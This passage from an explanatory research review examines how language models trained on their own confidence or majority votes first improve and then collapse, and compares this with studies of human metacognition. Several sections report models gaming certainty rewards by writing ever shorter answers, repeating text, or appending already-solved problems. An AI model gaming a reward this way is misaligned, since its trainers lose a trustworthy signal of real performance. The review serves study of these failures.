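| Training steps | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 |

At step 20, the model earned credit for 28 more answers, but it wasn't solving more problems. It had 291 right answers before training and 289 now, nearly all of them in the required format. By step 40, it had only 261. (The paper gives this last total as 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

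One algebra problem shows how the same change can first help and then hurt. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept checking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of entropy training, the model solved the problem briefly and correctly. After 80 steps, it rushed through the last sum, wrote −5x instead of −13x, and stopped. Words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" became rarer during training with self-certainty. These words often mark the points where a model reconsiders, and the model tends to be unsure about choosing them, so rewarding certainty discourages them.

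### A rise, then a collapse

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority votes and compared it with a copy trained on the true answers. At first, the majority-vote model did as well or better on three competition tests. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

He and colleagues varied four settings across five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. When the reward was based on majority votes, runs with 32 rollouts per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with eight or fewer did not collapse during a full pass over the data. More rollouts make each vote more reliable, but they seem to push the model towards the majority answer faster. A penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When the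 researchers combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the problems.

The five rewards failed in three ways:

- **Slow decline.** Self-certainty and majority voting held up best and did not collapse within one pass through the problems.
- **Ever shorter answers.** Sequence probability favours short answers, so the model could raise its reward simply by writing less.
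- **Repetition.** The two entropy rewards average certainty over the whole answer. Repeated text is easy to predict, so adding more of it raises the average.

These patterns also depend on the model. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell quickly under self-certainty training, from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80. Zhao and colleagues found that entropy training made Qwen2.5-1.5B answer every question with a single repeated character. They had noticed repetition in that model before training, so a reward may mostly amplify whichever bad habit a model already has.

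Scoring certainty with a fixed copy of the original model didn't solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, after about 100 updates the model started adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which the fixed copy scored as highly certain. Answers got much longer and accuracy collapsed. In the same comparison, a model scored by its own certainty, which changed during training, stayed stable.

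### Training on one question at a time

Average scores can hide what happens to individual questions, so He and colleagues also ran 25 experiments, each time training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a single MATH500 question for 100 rounds. They used an entropy reward and tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

In 22 of the 25 runs, the model's default answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became surer of it. In two runs it changed from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct even though the default answer was wrong. The model's certainty therefore contained information that its default answer didn't reflect. In the run that got worse, the highest-reward rollout kept switching between right and wrong.

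This is close to what the theorem predicts, and it resembles self-reinforcement in people. The next experiment fits less well. He and colleagues picked six questions on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, trained a model on each separately, and tested it on two other questions. The model's confidence in its wrong answers to the training questions increased, but its answers to both test questions changed from wrong to right.

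The two test questions were the two whose answers had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. He and colleagues therefore already knew that the model's certainty pointed to the right answers for both. The experiment shows that practising a mistake can improve other answers, but not how often it does.

### Small sets that did not collapse

Whether models collapsed also depended on the number of training questions. He and colleagues trained models on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions from DAPO, always for 600 steps with 32 questions per step. Models trained on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the three smallest sizes (32, 128 and 512) with different random seeds gave the same results.

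The models trained on small sets of questions did not collapse first, so going over the same mistakes does not seem to have caused the collapse. In 600 steps, a model sees each question in the smallest set 600 times and each question in the largest only about once. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few questions without changing much else. Consistent with this, the model trained on 32 questions moved only about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512.

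They then built a set of 32 questions that should have been the worst case, because the untrained model's most frequent answer to each was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, but the model's scores on two competition tests had improved.

In the experiments on people, practising with a misleading rule usually made participants worse at other cases where the rule failed. Training a model on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem may do less damage, because the error needn't come from a general rule. Even when its answer is wrong, the model can practise setting out its steps, finishing on time and putting the result where the program reads it. He et al. didn't check how much of the improvement came from such habits.

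### How wrong answers can point the right way

Wilson and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Each training step adds up the changes computed from many questions and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. They found that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The effect of errors therefore depends on whether the errors from different questions push the parameters in the same direction.

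If 100 errors each push the model one unit in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to a push of only about 10 units, compared with 100 units if they all pushed the same way. The useful changes from correctly labelled questions share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh scattered errors.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but they estimated that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

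They also deliberately reversed some of the right-or-wrong labels. Reversing up to 30% at random left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a single rule that marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right destroyed it. Rewards that favour confident answers on every question also did measurably worse than majority votes.

This could explain both the early success and the later collapse. At first, most wrong majority answers are specific to one question. But the model can make the error of answering 0 on any question, and once 0 begins to win votes, training on every question pushes the model towards it. Wilson and colleagues didn't observe this collapse, though, and the two kinds of update stayed aligned in the runs they examined. Their model trained on true answers still ended up with more accurate majority answers. They also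 expect errors to build up when a model is trained repeatedly on the same questions, which is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' stable runs on 32 questions.

### Shorter and shorter programs

Most of these experiments used mathematics, but *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* tested four certainty-based rewards on 6,753 programming problems. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length.

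At step 10, the model's answers averaged about 7,300 tokens. By step 100, the average had fallen to between 731 and 1,049, depending on the certainty reward. A copy trained on the results of real software tests still averaged about 5,300. The certainty-trained models also repeated themselves more and used fewer than half as many words associated with reasoning.

Accuracy rose and then fell in the models trained on their own certainty. The best certainty-based run solved 16.6% of LiveCodeBench problems at step 30, compared with 15.4% for the test-trained copy at step 100. By step 200, the model trained on self-certainty solved only 9.3%. Allowing longer answers improved the test-trained copy's results but helped the later certainty-trained models little.

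All four rewards divide by the length of the answer, so shorter answers did not automatically score higher. The answers may have shrunk because long reasoning contains many points of low confidence, each of which lowers the average. The models could raise their average confidence by leaving those points out.

The study also tested whether a short period of certainty training prepares a model to learn from real tests, and found no significant benefit. Zhao and colleagues had seen a small benefit in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B scored 67.2% on MATH500 after one pass with self-certainty and one with true answers, and 64.4% after two passes with true answers. The difference is 14 of the 500 questions.

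### Rewarding certainty more selectively

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues published a method meant to keep the early gains. It ranks each answer's tokens by certainty and compares answers at ten points in those rankings. One answer beats another only if it is more certain at eight or more of those points, so a few extremely certain passages can't decide the result. The method also ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens, which removes any incentive to write answers below that length. If every answer to a question earns the same reward, the method skips the question.

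The researchers trained three small models on the 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on 12 sets of mathematics and science questions. The table shows average accuracy. The results for plain self-certainty and majority voting come from the version of each model that did best on separate validation questions, while those for the selective method come from the final version.

| Model | Before | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Selective method | True answers |
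| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The selective method beat even training on the true answers on both Qwen models, but it did worse than majority voting on Llama. Simpler changes didn't have the same effect. When only the two most certain answers to each question were rewarded, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy peaked at 75.9%, higher than with plain self-certainty, but then fell to 6.1%. Discarding 40% of answers at random left its accuracy at 15.1%.

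The selective method clearly delays the decline, but these runs were too short to show whether it prevents one. They lasted 115 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run collapsed only after about 1,000.

### Are larger models more stable?

Lu and colleagues list the small size of their models as a limitation, and the same limitation applies to this whole line of research. The results described here come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have.

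The evidence up to that size is mixed. Zhao and colleagues' 7B and 14B models gained at least as much from training on self-certainty as from training on true answers, but only after the researchers simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and used more rollouts. With the original set-up, training broke down almost at once. The 7B model would solve the problem it was given and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this worse.

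He et al. compared two pairs of models and found that the larger one collapsed sooner in each. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and the 8B version of OctoThinker, a mathematics-focused relative of Llama, collapsed about 40 steps before the 3B version. He et al. suggest that larger models pick up errors in the reward more readily. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports a sharp decline under majority voting in Qwen3-8B-Base, as well as in two smaller models.

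A model's earlier training seems to matter at least as much as its size. Under majority voting, the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and a version also trained on worked examples lasted longer. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by about step 200, while a version trained on a stronger model's reasoning stayed accurate throughout.

He et al. turned these differences into a test of how much a model would gain from ordinary training on true answers. Their Model Collapse Step is the step at which the majority-vote reward agrees with the true reward on fewer than 1% of rollouts. Under settings that speed up collapse, seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters reached this point after 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longest also tended to gain the most from true answers. The test needed less than a fifth as much generated text as training all seven models on true answers.

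As He et al. define it, the test requires true answers, although they say it doesn't. Someone has to compare the reward with the true answers to know when agreement falls below 1%. Developers without an answer key might instead watch for the moment when all the rollouts agree, but the rollouts would also agree if the model had simply learned the right answers.

### Would random rewards have worked too?

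In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when rewards were based on true answers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right or which ones the model is sure of. This result complicates all of the gains described above. If random rewards can produce almost three-quarters of the gain from true answers, an equal gain from a confidence reward on the same model may owe little to confidence.

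The review describes three competing explanations. The first is that the training method favours habits the model already has, because its limit on changes to a token's probability may strengthen Qwen's tendency to reason in a style resembling computer code. The second is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training prompts Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The third is that strong models from any family can improve under random rewards.

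Memorised answers would explain why the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and why Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against this explanation, using training problems that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had never seen. But even with new training problems, the gains could still come from memorised answers if the model had already seen the test questions.

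*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides stronger evidence that memorised answers don't fully explain the gains. It reports an experiment in which an OLMo-2 model received strings of random tokens instead of mathematics problems, with an instruction to show its reasoning and put the answer on the last line. Rewards were assigned by coin toss. The model's accuracy on real problems that it hadn't trained on rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The results were very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Since there were no problems to solve, the model can't have learned any new mathematics. It probably got better at following the instruction, which *No Free Lunch* also found explained the early gains from certainty.

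But random rewards don't always help. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with them in the same set-up where self-certainty had worked, the model's performance fell severely. Confidence must have contributed something in that case, even if it only steered the model away from broken text. Their gains on OLMo-2 are also harder to attribute to memorised test answers, because its developers have published its training data, so anyone can check it.

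To separate the effect of confidence from the effect of training itself, researchers would need at least two comparison runs with the same model and settings, one with random rewards and one that rewards only the correct format. If training on confidence improved the model more than either comparison run did on problems written after the model's release, that would be good evidence that the model had learned from its confidence.

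## Do the conditions that protected people hold for language models?

Researchers have measured how well confidence tracks accuracy in many language models, mostly without then training the models on that confidence. The researchers did not set out to test the five conditions from research on people, so applying the conditions to their results is an inference.

### Condition 1 (first answers are mostly right): met in some domains

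People who judged faint patches without feedback improved when they were getting 85% right, but not when they were getting 65% right. Language models show a similar divide between mathematics problems they mostly get right and problems at the edge of their ability. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared majority-vote rewards with the answer key during training. The table shows the share of rollouts that were rewarded correctly. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and AIME is harder.

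| Model | Problems | Correct rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | AMC 2023 | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AMC 2023 | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AMC 2023 | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 61.4% |

These percentages make the votes look better than they were, because they count withholding a reward from a wrong answer that loses the vote as a correct decision. Suppose that out of 32 attempts, 6 give the same wrong answer, 2 give the right one, and the other 24 are all wrong in different ways. The vote wrongly rewards the 6 and withholds a reward from the 2, but it correctly gives the other 24 nothing, so it is 75% accurate even though every answer it rewards is wrong. By the end of the MATH500 run, 82% of the mistakes were rewards for wrong answers.

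The model with the most accurate rewards ended about one percentage point below a copy trained on true answers. Qwen3-1.7B, whose majority votes were less reliable, improved from 14.0% to 20.2% on AIME 2024 when trained on them, while a copy trained on true answers reached 24.7%. Its gain from majority votes was a little over half the gain from true answers.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through majority-vote training. Across three models and two sets of problems, the models could solve 44.5% of the problems before training. They got worse at 21.6% and learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before. The table shows how much the models differed on MATH500.

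| Model | Problems it got worse at | Problems it newly learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Lin and colleagues say Qwen3-4B was resilient because it could already reliably solve about three-quarters of its problems at the start of training. The Llama result is harder to interpret because the model's average score on MATH500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, which would be impossible if it had completely stopped solving 53.8% of the problems. Llama must have become only somewhat less reliable on many of them, unless the score comes from an earlier stage of training.

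A model that can solve problems may still start with a low score. Qwen3-4B solved 3.3% of AIME 2024 problems before majority-vote training and 36.7% afterwards. Majority voting would be unlikely to produce such a gain if 97% of the model's answers had really been wrong. The model probably lost marks at first for unfinished or badly formatted answers, as other Qwen models did. Condition 1 should therefore concern a model's accuracy once it can finish and format its answers properly.

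Even when the right answer is the most common one, it can lose if its lead is small. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied majority-vote training on multiple-choice questions. Each vote uses only a few rollouts, so the second most common answer sometimes wins by luck, and training then makes it more common. In the simplest version of their theory,

chance that the runner-up takes over = chance that a standard normal variable exceeds (initial gap ÷ noise)

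The gap is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. In one example, with eight rollouts per vote, the runner-up takes over in 30% of runs. According to the formula, either doubling the gap or making each training step a quarter as large would reduce this to 15%. Smaller steps would help because chance variation would average out over more votes before either answer was far ahead.

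### Condition 2 (confidence separates right from wrong): met in some domains

Some measures of a model's confidence are more informative than others. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence and token probabilities do not measure the same thing. Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities usually track accuracy better. The difference matters because psychologists usually study stated confidence in people, but none of the common intrinsic rewards uses it.

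*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested stated confidence by giving 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and asking how sure they were of every answer. Their metacognitive sensitivity ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.81. Average sensitivity was highest on applied and professional subjects (0.75) and lowest on natural science and formal reasoning (both 0.66). Formal reasoning includes mathematics, the subject researchers most often use for training on confidence.

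A newer or more accurate model doesn't necessarily have more informative confidence. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) used the same measure on 108 medical questions and found 0.92 for GPT-5 but 0.64 for the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-4.1-mini made more correct diagnoses than GPT-4.1-nano, yet its confidence was less informative (0.79 against 0.87).

Cacioli also shows that a score can improve for two reasons. The score for Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 0.71 in version 4.1 to 0.80 in version 4.5, partly because the newer version was less confident in mistakes that both versions made. The score for Google's Gemma rose from 0.57 to 0.77 between two generations, mainly because the newer model correctly answered most of the questions that the older one had confidently gotten wrong. On those it still got wrong, it was almost as confident as the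 older model.

This measure tends to rise with accuracy, so comparing models with people requires metacognitive efficiency, which corrects for accuracy. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports efficiencies from about 0.65 to 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. People averaged 0.87 in Hainguerlot and colleagues' dot-counting experiment. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but these models' stated confidence doesn't seem wholly different in quality from people's.

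Models do worse at judging their overall performance. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes an experiment by Trent Cash and colleagues (2025) in which people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after a task. People typically lowered their estimates afterwards, while the chatbots, if anything, raised theirs. Google's Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that three models' confidence also varied less with task difficulty than people's does.

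These last two findings are mostly about calibration, which matters less for learning. Steyvers and Peters note that Cash and colleagues found similar metacognitive sensitivity in people and models but did not correct for accuracy.

The evidence on token probabilities is weaker. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) calculated confidence from the probability that a model would answer "yes" rather than "no" when assessing itself. Before any special training, right and wrong answers often had similar confidence, and the measure distinguished them only slightly better than chance.

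The relation between token probability and accuracy can also change when a model reasons step by step. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off, combining six signals to predict whether an answer was right. A high probability for the final answer raised the predicted chance that it was right when reasoning was off, but lowered it when reasoning was on. One explanation is that after a long chain of reasoning, the probabilities of the last tokens mainly reflect how strongly the earlier steps commit the model to an answer. But the direction of one signal's effect depends on the other five, so the result doesn't prove that the probability would be misleading on its own.

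Agreement between attempts was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's experiments. For the two Qwen3 models, it scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH500 and between 0.81 and 0.89 on four other tests. This may help explain why majority voting has been one of the more durable intrinsic rewards.

However, nearly all these numbers come from comparing answers to different questions, whereas training compares attempts at the same question. Althoubi came closest to testing confidence within a question, by weighting the votes of a model's eight attempts according to signals such as token probability, entropy and answer length.

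Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighted voting was not significantly better than plain voting in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. This is an insensitive test, because weighting can't change the result when one answer has a large lead. Still, the results suggest that a model's certainty adds little information about which answer is right beyond what the vote counts already provide.

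### Condition 3 (errors are not systematic and confident): not met

A model's errors would scatter over many answers and lose the vote if they were random. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors that a model repeats. For each question, they generated a default answer and 15 randomly sampled ones, and they counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer other errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

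Confidence hardly helps to find these self-consistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a measure based on disagreement between answers scored 0.88 at separating right answers from ordinary errors. It scored 0.46 at separating right answers from self-consistent errors, slightly worse than chance. The score for token probabilities fell from 0.82 to 0.63.

Training by majority vote would neither reinforce nor correct an error that appears in every sampled answer, because a unanimous vote gives all the answers the same reward and so provides no training signal. The errors most at risk of being reinforced are those that are popular but not yet unanimous, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how their share of the vote grows from round to round. Certainty-based rewards lack this limited protection because they almost never tie.

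Reasoning makes a model's errors less frequent but more alike. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong attempts at the same problem would give the same answer. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Problems | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B | 38% | 51% |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-32B | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | Qwen3-8B | 14% | 26% |
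| AIME | Qwen3-32B | 10% | 19% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B | 61% | 74% |

The same model produced both columns, so differences in size or training data can't explain the change. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Training on confidence would then involve fewer misleading questions, but more agreement on the wrong answer to those that remain. Errors on the AIME problems were still fairly scattered, so the right answer can be the most common one even when fewer than half of the attempts reach it.

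Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, mostly on ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

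*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

These results resemble Koriat's misleading questions, on which most people confidently chose the same wrong answer. Steyvers and Peters compare his theory of confidence with inferring a model's confidence from how well its answers agree. Models may also draw on something like the shared pool of facts and associations he describes, since they learn from overlapping collections of text, but this is an inference. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause but leave the question open.

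Some of the agreement may come from a preference for certain answer letters. A habit of choosing "C", for example, would make errors coincide without any shared misconception. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern he found was a letter preference, and it came mainly from one small model. This preference can't explain Althoubi's results in open-ended mathematics, where the questions have no answer letters.

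Tan and colleagues also found less overlap between models than Kim and colleagues did. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The two findings are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that offered few options and that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions and included those that the second model got right. A second model can catch many of the first one's errors, but it helps least on questions that both get wrong.

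Consistency isn't a sign of safety in medicine either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) took mistakes that clinicians had documented and tested whether models repeated them when the same situation was worded differently. Among models with similar medical knowledge, the more self-consistent ones repeated more of these mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency about a particular medical concept did not predict where it would go wrong.

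### Condition 4 (the difficulty stays in an informative range): met in some domains

Developers who have the correct answers already control difficulty much as a staircase does. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) reports that they routinely discard tasks that a model always or never solves, because the training signal is strongest in between. If a model is right half of the time and gets eight rollouts per question, 99% of these groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. If it is right 95% of the time, only 34% of groups contain both, and the rest provide no comparison to learn from.

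The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for one language model. Its developers selected problems that were hard but solvable, and reselected them between stages as the model improved. They warn that when a model solves nearly everything, small errors in the automatic checker can dominate the remaining training signal. A model that checks itself by majority vote should be even more vulnerable, since the few rollouts that disagree with the majority may be the only correct ones.

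These filters normally depend on the answer key. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, selects questions by the average correctness of 16 rollouts. A developer who can calculate that could also train on the true answers. For questions without known answers, filters have to use agreement among the model's answers instead. He et al. describe R-Zero, a system in which one model writes problems for another and gets the highest reward when the solver's confidence is near 50%. Another system, SQLM, rewards problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

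Agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy when errors are systematic. Suppose 16 of 32 attempts at a problem give the same answer. A filter based on agreement would keep the problem whether or not that answer is right. If it is right, the problem is ideal for training, but if it is wrong, training will strengthen the mistake.

A target near 50% may also be too low for learning without feedback. That target makes sense when a checker has the correct answers, because right and wrong rollouts are then easy to compare. But the people who were right 65% of the time improved only with feedback, so a model training on its own votes might do better on questions that are somewhat easier for it. The analogy between people and models is loose, because in open-ended mathematics an answer with half of the votes can be far ahead of the next most common one.

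### Condition 5 (confidence has a standard that learning does not move): not met

A language model's answers and its confidence come from the same parameters, so training that changes one can change the other, even when the reward has nothing to do with confidence. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models trained only to predict text usually have fairly well-calibrated token probabilities, but the later training that turns them into assistants makes this calibration significantly worse. One reason is that some of the programs that score answers during this later training favour confident answers whether or not they are right.

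Rewarding a model for matching true answers doesn't prevent overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards and found that rewarding only correctness made models the most overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that such a reward pushes a model to put all of its probability on a single correct solution. A model that divided its probability among several correct solutions would earn the same reward, but the reward doesn't encourage it to keep more than one.

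Overconfidence alone would do little harm to a learner that only compares its answers with one another. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that after training on true answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave its responses higher probabilities, and the average gap between correct and incorrect ones narrowed. The narrower gap is more serious because it made the model's confidence less useful for telling correct responses from incorrect ones.

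A model rewarded from an answer key can keep learning even if its confidence becomes less informative, because the key still identifies the right answers. But if confidence is the reward, each loss of information makes the next round of training less reliable. A person's confidence can drift too, as in the scratch-card game, but people practising on faint patches kept getting new evidence from the patches. A model that trains on a fixed set of problems gets no new evidence about their answers.

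### How far does the comparison with people hold?

The most obvious difference is that language models get far more practice. Each person in the experiment at 65% and 85% accuracy made 1,920 judgments, while even Zhao and colleagues' short training run scored about 52,500 solutions. With that much practice, people might also show something like collapse, since the best-fitting model of the scratch-card game sets no limit on how far preferences can grow.

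People also forget, and they meet new evidence that can change their minds. Most of the students who received false feedback about line positions recovered when it stopped, at least when the categories were clear. Models seem to recover much less easily. Hwang and colleagues counted a question as locked once one answer reached 95% probability. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the locked one on any of the 1,792 locked questions. Lin and colleagues report that models rarely recovered on a problem once a wrong answer had taken hold.

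The learning process also differs in what it rewards. Training on confidence adjusts a model thousands of times to make it more confident, whereas people may learn from feeling sure without anyone adjusting their brains to make them feel surer. The training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including repeating text or giving the same final answer to every question. A person judging faint patches has no comparable shortcut, because her confidence depends partly on how clear each patch looks.

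Finally, what a model learns from one question spreads to others. In Guggenmos and colleagues' experiment, practice on one axis did not help people on the other. In a language model, all questions share the same parameters. Hwang and colleagues found that this sharing even affects which of two leading answers to a single question wins. When training makes the less popular answers rarer, it can also make whichever leading answer the network represents similarly less likely, so the answer in second place may win. Even with up to 64 questions training together, they could still predict the outcomes better than a standard statistical model fitted to the results.

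Prediction 1 holds up best despite these differences. Majority-vote training works nearly as well as training on true answers when a model's votes are mostly right, and falls further behind on harder problems. But the prediction needs two changes. It should depend on the right answer's lead in votes over the most common wrong answer, and it should allow that a low score can reflect poor formatting as much as a lack of ability.

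Prediction 2, that better metacognitive sensitivity leads to more learning, is plausible but untested. A good test would take several models with similar accuracy, measure how well each model's confidence separates right from wrong attempts at the same question, and then train each one on its own confidence. Existing rankings of models can't replace that measurement because they mostly compare confidence across different questions and often use stated confidence.

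Prediction 3 holds for single questions but not for a model's overall performance. A popular wrong answer usually becomes more popular, as it did when He and colleagues trained on one question at a time. But unrelated errors can cancel out in the shared parameters, and a model can learn useful habits from questions it gets wrong. Overall performance is most likely to suffer when errors share a cause, as they do when people follow a misleading rule.

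One half of prediction 4 follows from the arithmetic of majority voting, since a question that a model always answers correctly produces no training signal. The other half, about adding easy questions to hard ones, is still open. It seems more likely to hold for models than for people, because what a model learns from one question carries over so much to others, but this could also spread a bad habit from the hard questions to the easy ones.

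Prediction 5, that scoring answers with a fixed copy of the starting model would delay the decline, fails in its original form. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, training with the fixed copy failed, while training with a changing one stayed stable. The songbird case may differ because a zebra finch's fixed target is the correct song, whereas the copy is only an earlier version of the model's own judgment. Because the copy never changes, training can eventually produce the kinds of text that the copy wrongly scores as certain. A fixed standard for a language model therefore also has to be right about the unusual answers that training will produce.

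## How much outside feedback keeps such learning reliable?

A fixed copy of an earlier version of a language model is a poor standard for judging the model's answers. An answer key, or a person or program that can check the work, is better. Because these checks cost money, developers need to know how few are enough and when in training to use them.

In a 1974 study, the psychologist Karl Newell had people practice a movement and stopped giving them feedback at different stages. Those who lost the feedback early got worse, while those who lost it late did not. The late group had probably learned by then what a correct movement felt like, so they could judge their own attempts.

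Adults need a certain amount of feedback before they can learn unfamiliar foreign speech sounds, a problem Wright and colleagues studied in 2019. But feedback needn't follow every answer. When Balsdon and colleagues gave feedback on a random half of the trials, people used their confidence on the other half.

Early feedback protects learners only if it lasts until they have found the right rule. After three blocks of feedback in the category experiment by Bröker, Love and Dayan, many people still ended up sorting by the misleading feature. Even learners who have found an accurate rule can abandon it once the labels stop, as people did in experiments by Kalish and colleagues.

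### Does feedback still reach a confident learner?

Research on general knowledge suggests that when people are shown the right answers, they are more likely to correct the errors they were most confident in. Butterfield and Metcalfe found this "hypercorrection effect" in 2001, when they asked people questions, had them rate their confidence, showed them the right answers and later tested them again. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to a correction that surprises them.

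Perception experiments suggest the opposite. Rollwage and colleagues (2020) had people judge the direction of moving dots and then showed them more dots. After a confident judgment, people's brain activity reflected new evidence for it but little of the evidence against it.

*Confidence regulates feedback processing during human probabilistic learning* found a similar effect with explicit feedback. In each block of 16 trials, people learned which of two mouse buttons went with each of two pictures. A right answer produced a smiling face 75% of the time and a displeased face otherwise, and these odds were reversed for a wrong answer. People knew the odds. The researchers analysed data from 25 people in each of three experiments.

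Accuracy levelled off above 90% about four trials before confidence did, so the researchers could study a period when confidence kept rising but accuracy barely changed. When a right answer produced a displeased face, people lost less confidence late in this period than early in it. Their P300, a brain wave that reflects how much attention people pay to feedback, was also weaker when they had been more confident on the previous trial (p < 0.001).

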